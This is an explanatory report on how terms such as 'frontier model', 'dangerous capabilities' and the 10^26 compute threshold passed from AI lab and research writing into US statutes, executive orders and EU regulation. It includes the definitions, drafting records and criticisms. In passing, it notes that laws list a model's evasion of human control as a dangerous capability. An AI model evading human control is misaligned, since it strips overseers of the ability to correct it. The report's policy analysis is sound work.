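# How safety terms coined by AI labs entered laws, standards and procurement rules

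## How a technical term becomes a legal one

Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers and officials in the United States and the European Union wrote their first rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they took much of the vocabulary from the people who build and study those models. The companies that train them, called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By 2023, lab staff and researchers close to them were writing about "frontier models" (the most capable models of their time), "dangerous capabilities" (abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon) and "responsible scaling" (a lab's promise to add safeguards, or to stop, as its models reach set levels of danger). State statutes and presidential orders now use these phrases or similar ones, and European law has its own parallel terms.

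Researchers can leave a technical term loosely defined, but legislators cannot. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to that category. When the definition is vague, cautious companies do more than the law requires, others do too little and face penalties, and the public pays for the litigation.

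### What a statutory definition does

Most statutes open with a list of definitions, and the duties that follow rely on them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses definitions that build on one another, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, and a large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

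A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It does not have to write a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits the most serious risks. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has none of these duties, however capable the model is.

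Definitions also determine what the duties cover. SB 53 defines a "frontier AI framework" as a written set of technical and organizational procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A large developer's protocols on job losses, however careful, would not by themselves count as a framework. The definition of "catastrophic risk" requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. A biased hiring model that harms thousands of applicants one at a time falls outside that definition.

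Legislators can change a law's reach by changing what a term covers, without changing the duties the law imposes. The EU did this in July 2026. Under its AI Act, some AI systems count as high-risk because they are "safety components" of products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed from that group the systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or other purposes unrelated to safety. It kept any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The removed systems no longer have the high-risk duties that came with being safety components.

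*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of terminology from the same institute, sorts definitions by how they change a word's ordinary meaning. Some set a boundary on that meaning, some extend it to things people would not normally include, some exclude things from it, and many do more than one of these. SB 53 does all three. Its 10^26 figure sets a boundary, its counting of fine-tuning extends the meaning, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in much the same form. Where a statute leaves a term undefined, courts in many jurisdictions default to its ordinary meaning, so a court might not read "frontier AI" the way a researcher meant it.

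The same review warns about locking in the wrong word or number. In the 1990s US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary hardware soon overtook it, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. Deciding who may make such revisions is therefore a large part of designing a rule. An agency can usually update a regulation's definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute's, but the statute has more democratic legitimacy and survives more kinds of legal challenge. California's legislators kept the power to revise. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

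### The instruments and their force

A definition's legal force depends on the document that contains it. The weakest type of document is the voluntary commitment, a public promise by companies, often made at a government's invitation. The labs that made such commitments to the White House in July 2023 took on no new legal duty.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can affect companies only through powers those agencies already have under statute, and a later president can cancel it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from labs on their largest models, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Trump's own Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead sets up a voluntary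 framework through which labs can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models and creates no right enforceable in court.

A statute binds everyone who fits its definitions, and the state can penalise those who disobey. SB 53, for example, carries civil penalties. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, has similar force in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own laws.

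Much of the technical detail behind the AI Act is in less binding texts. The European Commission describes the Act as leaving "concrete technical solutions and operationalisation to industry-driven standards and codes of practice". A code of practice is a set of detailed commitments that companies can choose to sign. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may invite the providers of those models to help draw one up, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". Signing is useful because providers of the most capable models may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until a harmonised standard exists.

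As adopted in 2024, Article 56 of the Act let the Commission approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union", which would have made it more than a promise among signatories. The July 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July according to Digital Policy Alert, removed that provision. The Commission can still write common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. It also issues guidelines on how it interprets the Act. These are not binding, but they will guide enforcement, as Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes, so a prudent company will take them into account.

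A harmonised standard is a voluntary technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal publishes its reference, any model that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show by other means that it complies. The people who choose a standard's vocabulary can therefore have more effect on daily compliance than its voluntary status suggests. The standards for high-risk systems have run late, however, and the delay is one of the stated reasons for the 2026 amendment.

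The last instrument is the procurement clause, a term in a contract between a government and a supplier. It binds only the company that signs, and the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of the contract. That can be enough to make a lab that wants government business comply, and no legislature has to vote on the wording.

### Where the terms came from

It is common to call the whole vocabulary "lab-coined". That is accurate for only a small part of it.

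"Responsible scaling policy" has the best claim to being a term coined by an AI lab, although the nonprofit evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. The term "capability thresholds", meaning the levels of danger at which new safeguards begin, spread through documents of this type.

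"Frontier model" and "dangerous capabilities" are plain English phrases older than the debate, but they took on their regulatory sense in 2023 papers written jointly by people from labs, universities and policy institutes. Half the authors worked outside the labs, so the terms are neither solely lab-coined nor solely academic.

Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models coined "foundation model" in 2021 for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. California's definition derives from theirs, according to Lenhart, Adams and colleagues in Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a collection of commentaries on legal definitions of AI.

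Other terms came from older fields. Bank regulators used "systemic risk", and insurers "catastrophic risk", long before anyone applied either phrase to AI. "Dual-use" comes from the control of technologies that serve both peaceful and harmful ends, such as nuclear power and the engineering of viruses. Lenhart and colleagues trace both the word and a way of regulating to those controls. They say US officials treated very large amounts of training compute (the arithmetic that goes into training a model) as a marker of where to look for danger, much as earlier regimes treated fissile material.

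Governments then combined these terms into new phrases and wrote a new test for each. The Biden order's "dual-use foundation model" joins "dual-use", a security term, to "foundation model", a term from Stanford. During negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", but the final text uses "general-purpose AI model", with a stricter tier for those "with systemic risk". The Trump order's "covered frontier model" adds the legal drafter's adjective "covered" to the research term "frontier model".

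### How to tell that a term has moved

Finding the same words in a paper and then in a law is the most obvious evidence that a term has migrated. Taken alone, it is also the weakest, because matching words can suggest borrowing that didn't happen and miss borrowing that did. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that passes a compute threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities, not a compute threshold. A word search would count these as one term. The word can even be used for branding, as in a bill two members of Congress proposed in July 2026 whose full title spells out FRONTIER, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

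A word search can also miss a transfer when legislators keep the idea but drop the phrase. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities", and legislators later folded that definition into the one for "catastrophic risk", according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis.

A shared number is harder to explain away as coincidence, and 10^26 appears in the Biden order of 2023, California's vetoed SB 1047 of 2024, SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its legal role has varied, however. In the Biden order it was the sole interim test for general-purpose models. The final version of SB 1047 added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, and so did the original RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The repeated number is better evidence that one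 government copied another than that either copied a lab.

Lists of risks can match too. The Biden order named three examples of dangerous tasks: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyber operations; and evasion of human control. SB 53 lists the same three in the same order, with some changes. For example, it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The close match suggests that SB 53 took its list from the order, but weapons of mass destruction came first in lists of this sort decades before AI labs existed, so both may have drawn on an earlier source.

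The best evidence of how a term entered a law is a record of the drafting, such as a committee analysis, a public comment, or a bill that reproduces another's text. SB 53 has a good record: the California Assembly analysis describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of a working group that the governor had convened, and the statute's own findings describe safety frameworks as something that the major developers had "already voluntarily established". The evidence is clearer for New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and MultiState both describe an amendment that brought the state's law close to California's, and MultiState notes that California's language replaced much of the original text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that Illinois followed the same template for its definitions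 and thresholds. Such records seldom show who first suggested a particular sentence, or whether legislators would have written something similar unprompted.

### Chronology, 2021 to December 2026

The New York dates below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois date from Capitol News Illinois.

| Date | Official text | Kind | Main category |
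|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | European Commission's proposal for the AI Act | Proposed EU regulation | High-risk AI system |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments by leading AI companies | Voluntary commitment | Models beyond the current industry frontier |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order; revoked 20 January 2025 | Dual-use foundation model |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration | Frontier AI |
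| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Voluntary commitment | Frontier AI |
| 13 June 2024 | EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 | EU regulation; in force 1 August 2024 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
| September 2024 | US Commerce Department reporting rule | Proposed regulation | Dual-use foundation model |
| 24 September 2024 | White House budget office memo M-24-18 | Procurement rule | AI that agencies buy |
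| 29 September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Bill; vetoed | Covered model |
| 3 April 2025 | White House budget office memo M-25-22 | Procurement rule | AI that agencies buy |
| June 2025 | California Report on Frontier AI Policy | Advisory report | Frontier model |
| 10 July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Code of practice | General-purpose AI model, including those with systemic risk |
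| 18 July 2025 | Commission guidelines on general-purpose AI models | Non-binding guidelines | General-purpose AI model |
| 29 September 2025 | California SB 53 | State statute | Frontier model |
| 19 December 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as first signed | State statute | Frontier model |
| 27 March 2026 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | State statute; in effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier model |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | Covered frontier model |
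| 6 July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | State statute | Frontier model |
| 8 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 | EU regulation; in force 27 July 2026 | Amends the AI Act |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Federal bill | Most advanced AI models |

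## "Frontier model": where the term came from and what it competed with

"Frontier" was an ordinary adjective for new technology long before anyone used it for a class of AI models. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, traced its history in *Frontier AI*, an October 2023 post on the blog Making Science Public. The Oxford English Dictionary defines the adjective as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology", and the earlier of its two examples, from 1955, concerns guided missiles. Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for "frontier AI" and found the first uses in about 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". Scopus, a database of academic articles, returned only nine results, the earliest a 2019 article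 by Chinese researchers on medical AI.

These early uses are neutral or hopeful and do not refer to particular models. "Frontier AI research" meant research at the forefront. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) dates the use of "frontier AI" for powerful foundation models to 2018, but Nerlich's examples from that year do not support such a specific meaning.

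Nerlich began looking into the term because of an argument on Twitter. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the UK government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" for its upcoming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "Frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in a 2023 paper that had a few OpenAI co-authors, "but predominantly others".

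Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, which was in print five years earlier. He was closer to the truth about its regulatory meaning, because OpenAI staff helped write the paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh found. But Nerlich's history jumps from 2019 to 2023, and Ó hÉigeartaigh understood that people had used the term before the paper came out. Lab staff may well have used it, or even defined it, in 2021 or 2022.

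### Most capable, or dangerous

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) contains an older definition than the one Ó hÉigeartaigh found. It "loosely" defines frontier models as those that both come close to, or exceed, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

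Shevlane and colleagues do not include danger in this definition. They argue separately that frontier models are especially risky, because more capable models can do harm in more ways and researchers understand new kinds of models less well.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined "frontier AI" by possible harm as well as ability. The paper uses the term for "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety.

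The paper has 24 authors. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. The other 16 came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, although one of them had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. A simple count supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. But the paper credits three people with significant contributions that included writing and research, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The third, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy institute. OpenAI posted the paper on its website, as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), the day it came out.

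Anderljung and colleagues joined the two ideas because dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without anyone having planned or predicted them, so a regulator cannot list the dangerous models in advance. Many of the safeguards they proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so their definition covers models that "could" have such capabilities. At the time, they did not think that any deployed model posed severe risks of this kind, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might. They suggested looking for dangerous models among those that advance the state of the art, treating greater capability than existing models as a sign that a model may be dangerous.

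The paper says that its definition of "frontier AI" is not precise enough for regulation and that the term describes a "dynamic category". A model might leave the category, for instance, as society improves its defenses. An appendix considers several legal definitions, including one that would cover only models more capable than those already shown to be safe, and finds none fully satisfying.

On 26 July 2023, less than three weeks after the paper, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google's launch announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition does not mention danger. It is close to the scope of the commitments leading labs had made to the White House five days earlier, which covered models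 beyond the current industry frontier.

Read literally, the Forum's sentence excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced one. Yet the Forum offered membership to companies that already developed and deployed frontier models. It later adopted a more workable definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum says it deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could take part.

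The two meanings soon merged. A news report in Dawn on the Forum's launch said that frontier models are more sophisticated than earlier ones and "also have capabilities that could be dangerous". The Forum's definition did not include dangerous capabilities.

In October 2023, after a series of workshops with people from industry, universities and civil society, Helen Toner and Timothy Fist again separated two meanings of "frontier AI" in *Regulating the AI Frontier*: models at or beyond the cutting edge, and any model above a certain level of risk. They placed the Anderljung definition in the second group and noted that it didn't match the normal use of "frontier", because the category would gradually fill up with models far behind the state of the art. They preferred the cutting-edge meaning for regulation. Neither was a complete outsider, since Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit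 and Fist was a co-author of the Anderljung paper.

### From the UK Taskforce to Bletchley

The UK government used both meanings within about two months. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, saying the new name reflected the group's focus. The announcement described frontier AI as foundation models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security".

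Nerlich noticed that this wording matches, almost word for word, a definition that Anderljung, Schuett and Trager wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI in a summary of the July paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. None of the three worked at OpenAI. In this case at least, the government's phrasing came from a policy institute, although the underlying definition came from the paper itself, which OpenAI staff had helped to write.

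For the summit, officials used a different definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which covers versatile general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It no longer mentions danger, and its wording is very close to the Forum's. Both texts include the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and both compare a model with the capabilities "present in" the most advanced ones. Officials could have arrived at this wording independently, but they probably adapted the Forum's sentence. They also corrected it by adding "match or", which brought today's leading models into the category.

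The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023 kept this definition and widened it. In the passage quoted in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, they said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, which they took to include "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A narrow model is built for a single kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded such models.

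The definition that left out narrow models lasted longer. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* takes its definition from a UK government document for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. That document again describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The article also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have adopted the term "frontier AI".

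### The rival terms

Officials had many other terms to choose from. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* counts 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems, and notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

"Foundation model" was the strongest competitor. Stanford's 2021 definition covers models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. It does not rank models or mention harm, so a modest model can qualify as easily as a leading one. The Anderljung definition starts with the term "foundation model" and narrows it.

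The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so that software for a sensitive use would face stricter rules than software for a trivial one. ChatGPT and similar tools, which became popular in late 2022, had no single purpose to sort by. According to Lenhart and colleagues, the EU institutions disagreed about what to do. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, whatever their risk category. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European companies. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties for models with "high impact capabilities", and the final text also has tiers.

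The name changed during these negotiations. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who advise governments, quotes a draft that was current in 2023. That draft defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that people could adapt to many uses it wasn't specifically designed for. The final Act defines a general-purpose AI *model*, the trained component that companies build into their products. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before a market release.

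The EU's drafters probably had little reason to consider "frontier". They already had their own term when the July 2023 paper came out, and Anderljung and colleagues say they avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU was using it. "Frontier" would also have been too narrow for the Act's basic duties, which make sense even for models that have never led the field. Every provider of a general-purpose model must supply documentation to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, with some relief for open-source models.

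For the upper tier, however, the drafters needed a way to identify the leading models, and they in effect defined frontier models without using the word "frontier". Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The UK had used nearly the same wording for its summit. Governments signed the Bletchley text while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, so the drafters could plausibly have borrowed the wording.

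The United States took the other half of the Anderljung definition. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a "dual-use foundation model" was a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers), that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The definition did not depend on how a model compared with its competitors. A model with the underlying ability counted even if its safeguards blocked every dangerous request.

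On 30 October 2023, the same day as that order, the Group of Seven (G7) countries issued principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop "advanced AI systems". The guide to policy terms recommends "advanced AI" as a default because it is neutral and free of jargon, but says its users will generally have to explain what counts as advanced. The phrase is therefore much more convenient for a voluntary code than for a statute.

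"Frontier" has since become the general label, even in descriptions of laws that do not use the term. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, describes the EU AI Act as imposing requirements on "frontier AI developers".

### Two hard cases

The differences between these definitions matter most for models that are capable or dangerous but not both. Examples include a model that led the field two years ago and a small model that can only design proteins or pathogens, but does so well enough to be dangerous.

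| Definition | Leading model, two years on | Small, dangerous biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Out | Out |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | In, if it could still be dangerous | Out |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Out | Out |
| Frontier Model Forum, later version | Out, once a better model has been in wide use for a year | Out |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | In, if it performs well at a dangerous task | Out |
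| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Out | Probably in |
| EU AI Act, "high-impact capabilities", 2024 | Out | Out |

The guide to policy terms gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as an example of the first case. It was at the frontier in 2023 but would presumably drop out once a much more powerful GPT-5 was released. It has since dropped out. Sexton's list of frontier models as of May 2026 has one model from each of seven labs, none of them from 2023, and OpenAI's is GPT-5.5. GPT-4's abilities have not declined, so anyone who thought it dangerous in 2023 would need a reason other than its leaving the frontier, such as better defenses, to think it safe now.

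The legal tests that governments have attached to these terms can classify a model differently from the definitions. California's test for a "frontier model" uses a fixed numerical threshold, so a model that passes it remains a "frontier model" even after competitors release more capable ones.

The biology model falls outside almost every definition because it is not general. Anderljung and colleagues knew that narrow models could be dangerous. They cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for highly toxic molecules and found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They left such systems out because they thought other laws could handle them better. Someone who builds a model to maximize toxicity intends the harm or can at least foresee it, which makes liability easier to establish. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune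 for the same purpose would still count as frontier AI.

This reasoning works for a tool designed to find poisons, but less well for one designed to find medicines. Toner and Fist mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, and suggest that more advanced models of that kind could pose serious risks even though their makers mean no harm. They left open how to treat narrow models. The Biden order dealt with that question outside the definition, by setting a separate, lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

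The Bletchley Declaration is the exception, though its wording is ambiguous. The phrase about matching or exceeding today's most advanced models comes at the end of the sentence and might also apply to narrow AI. Even then, a specialized biology model could meet the requirement if the comparison covers only biology.

### Objections to the word, and the case for it

Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024), published in *AI and Ethics*, called on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" because the term is harmful. Other critics have objected to the word's imagery. An essay on Schneier on Security argues that the idea of a frontier gave people permission for imperialism and exploitation in American history, and that the same could easily happen with AI. The version published in Jacobin as *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) adds the charge, in its subheading,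 that AI's big-tech owners use the image to "declare themselves accountable to no one and no law".

Later laws do not fit that charge well, since California, New York and Illinois have all put "frontier" into statutes that impose duties on those same owners. The word may still help the industry in smaller ways. According to the guide to policy terms, it has positive associations in Washington because of President Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. The guide also warns that people who use the term may seem more sympathetic to industry, since the companies have converged on it. Nerlich compares the word to the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit, because "frontier" can suggest either pioneering work or existential danger.

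Stilgoe objected mainly to what the term leaves out. He called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary" and wanted governments to discuss people's actual hopes and fears. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, has similarly argued that looking for hypothetical dangers distracts from the inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing and job interviews. There is some evidence of this distraction, since Nerlich records that justice, workers' rights, policing and the climate were topics for a fringe event the day before the summit.

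The word "imaginary" is now hard to defend, at least for cyberattacks. By spring 2026, Sexton reports, Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because the models were so effective at attacking and defending computer systems. The complaint about neglect, however, would hold even if every frontier risk were real.

Supporters of a narrow term largely accept this point. Toner and Fist say that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, and that policymakers who looked only at frontier AI would neglect these harms. They defend singling out a few models on practical grounds. The largest systems are a small fraction of all AI in use, and new and poorly understood abilities are likely to appear in them first. These systems also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so rules that apply only to them spare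 small companies. This is a good argument for a frontier category, provided that governments also regulate the rest. A government with time for only one AI law would have to weigh this argument against Stilgoe's priorities.

A harder problem is that the danger from a model can grow after it leaves the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues observe that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one or two years, and that copies can spread much faster. Within a week of Meta announcing its LLaMA model in 2023, users had posted it on several websites without permission. A definition that covers only the leading models therefore drops a model at about the time when the most people can get it or an equivalent.

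Defenders of a moving definition can reply that by the time a model falls outside it, some duties, such as testing before release, have served their purpose, and everyone has had time to learn what the model can do and prepare for it. This reply is weaker for duties that continue after release, such as monitoring a model and reporting incidents. Legislators who want those duties to last need a test that doesn't change as the field advances, and in California, New York and Illinois they chose a fixed amount of training compute.

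## Training compute as the legal test of a frontier model

A lab needs to know whether a law will cover a model before training it. It can't tell in advance whether the model will be at the "frontier", because nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, and a competitor's release can move the frontier before training ends. To give labs a legal definition they could apply in advance, Anderljung and colleagues suggested basing it on what goes into a model, such as data, algorithms and computing power, instead of on how the finished model performs. Labs plan the computing power for a large training run for technical and financial reasons, so they know the approximate total beforehand.

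Before training a model, developers know how much compute and data they will use and how many parameters the model will have. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, many people consider training compute the best of these three measures because it tracks performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also lists practical advantages: officials can detect large amounts of compute, count it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the chips.

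### What the scaling laws support

The evidence that compute predicts ability came largely from labs. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell smoothly as training compute (C) grew, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. In 2022, a DeepMind team confirmed that loss falls predictably with compute, but revised these "scaling laws" after finding that labs had been building models too large for the amount of training text they used.

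Anderljung and colleagues infer from this research that a foundation model trained with more compute is more likely to have dangerous capabilities. They also caution that loss was an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks, because models sometimes got worse at a task as they grew, or improved at it suddenly. The scaling laws are good evidence that a model with ten times the compute will be more capable overall, but much weaker evidence that it will be able to help someone build a weapon. *Legal Considerations* similarly argues that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that legal definitions built from layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose.

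### Who chose 10^26

The earliest known proposal close to the eventual rule came from the president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023, Matheny (2023) proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, and gave "10^27 bit operations" as an example of a large run. In June, he told a House committee that companies should report runs above 10^26 operations (Matheny, 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The lower figure may reflect a change of units. If an operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations, as in US export rules for chips, the April figure equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. With 8-bit numbers, it equals 1.25 × 10^26.

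RAND's next testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), delivered on 19 September, proposed security requirements for frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Six weeks later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require reports on models above that threshold.

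The 7 November 2023 version of the Anderljung paper gives the same number in its appendix, but without a "definite recommendation". It describes one simple approach, which would cover any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (floating-point operations). It also suggests exempting models below that figure, to spare small and academic developers, and a footnote estimates that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more. Since this version came out eight days after the order, it cannot by itself show that the number was in the July text.

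An administration official told a briefing that the threshold was meant to exclude current models but probably cover the next generation, Henshall (2023) reported in TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*. The research organization Epoch estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable public model, took about a fifth of the threshold amount. An official quoted by MeriTalk added that the rule would not cover systems trained by "graduate students or even professors". These are reasons to set the threshold a little above GPT-4's training compute, and 10^26 is the first power of ten above it. They do not show that models become dangerous at that level, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold arbitrary.

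It is less clear who proposed the figure to the White House. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for the section of the order that contains the threshold. The letter is openly hostile to RAND and the administration, and it exaggerates in saying that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments of frontier models and the power to hold back unsafe ones, but the order only made labs report on their own tests and safeguards. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson described the organization's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

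The 10^26 figure therefore most likely reached the order through RAND, given the matching number and statute and the reported drafts. None of these documents names the official who chose the figure, and RAND may have been repeating one that researchers already used among themselves.

### From placeholder to statute

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set 10^26 operations as a temporary threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting, which it was then to update regularly. Biological models had a separate threshold of 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, a speed that news reports sometimes confused with the 10^26 total. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

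California's legislators put the interim number into a bill. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test was meant to keep the law useful as labs learned to get more from less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a requirement that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. As *Legal Considerations* explains, the May version would have covered more models as training became more efficient, but the final version would have covered fewer as computing became cheaper.

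In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order on AI and California's SB 1047 had used the same threshold, but Trump revoked the order and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's additional requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier foundation model, according to the text in AGORA. This partly addresses a concern in the Anderljung appendix that one company could release a model just below the threshold and another could train it further, because the second company would apparently have to count the first one's compute.

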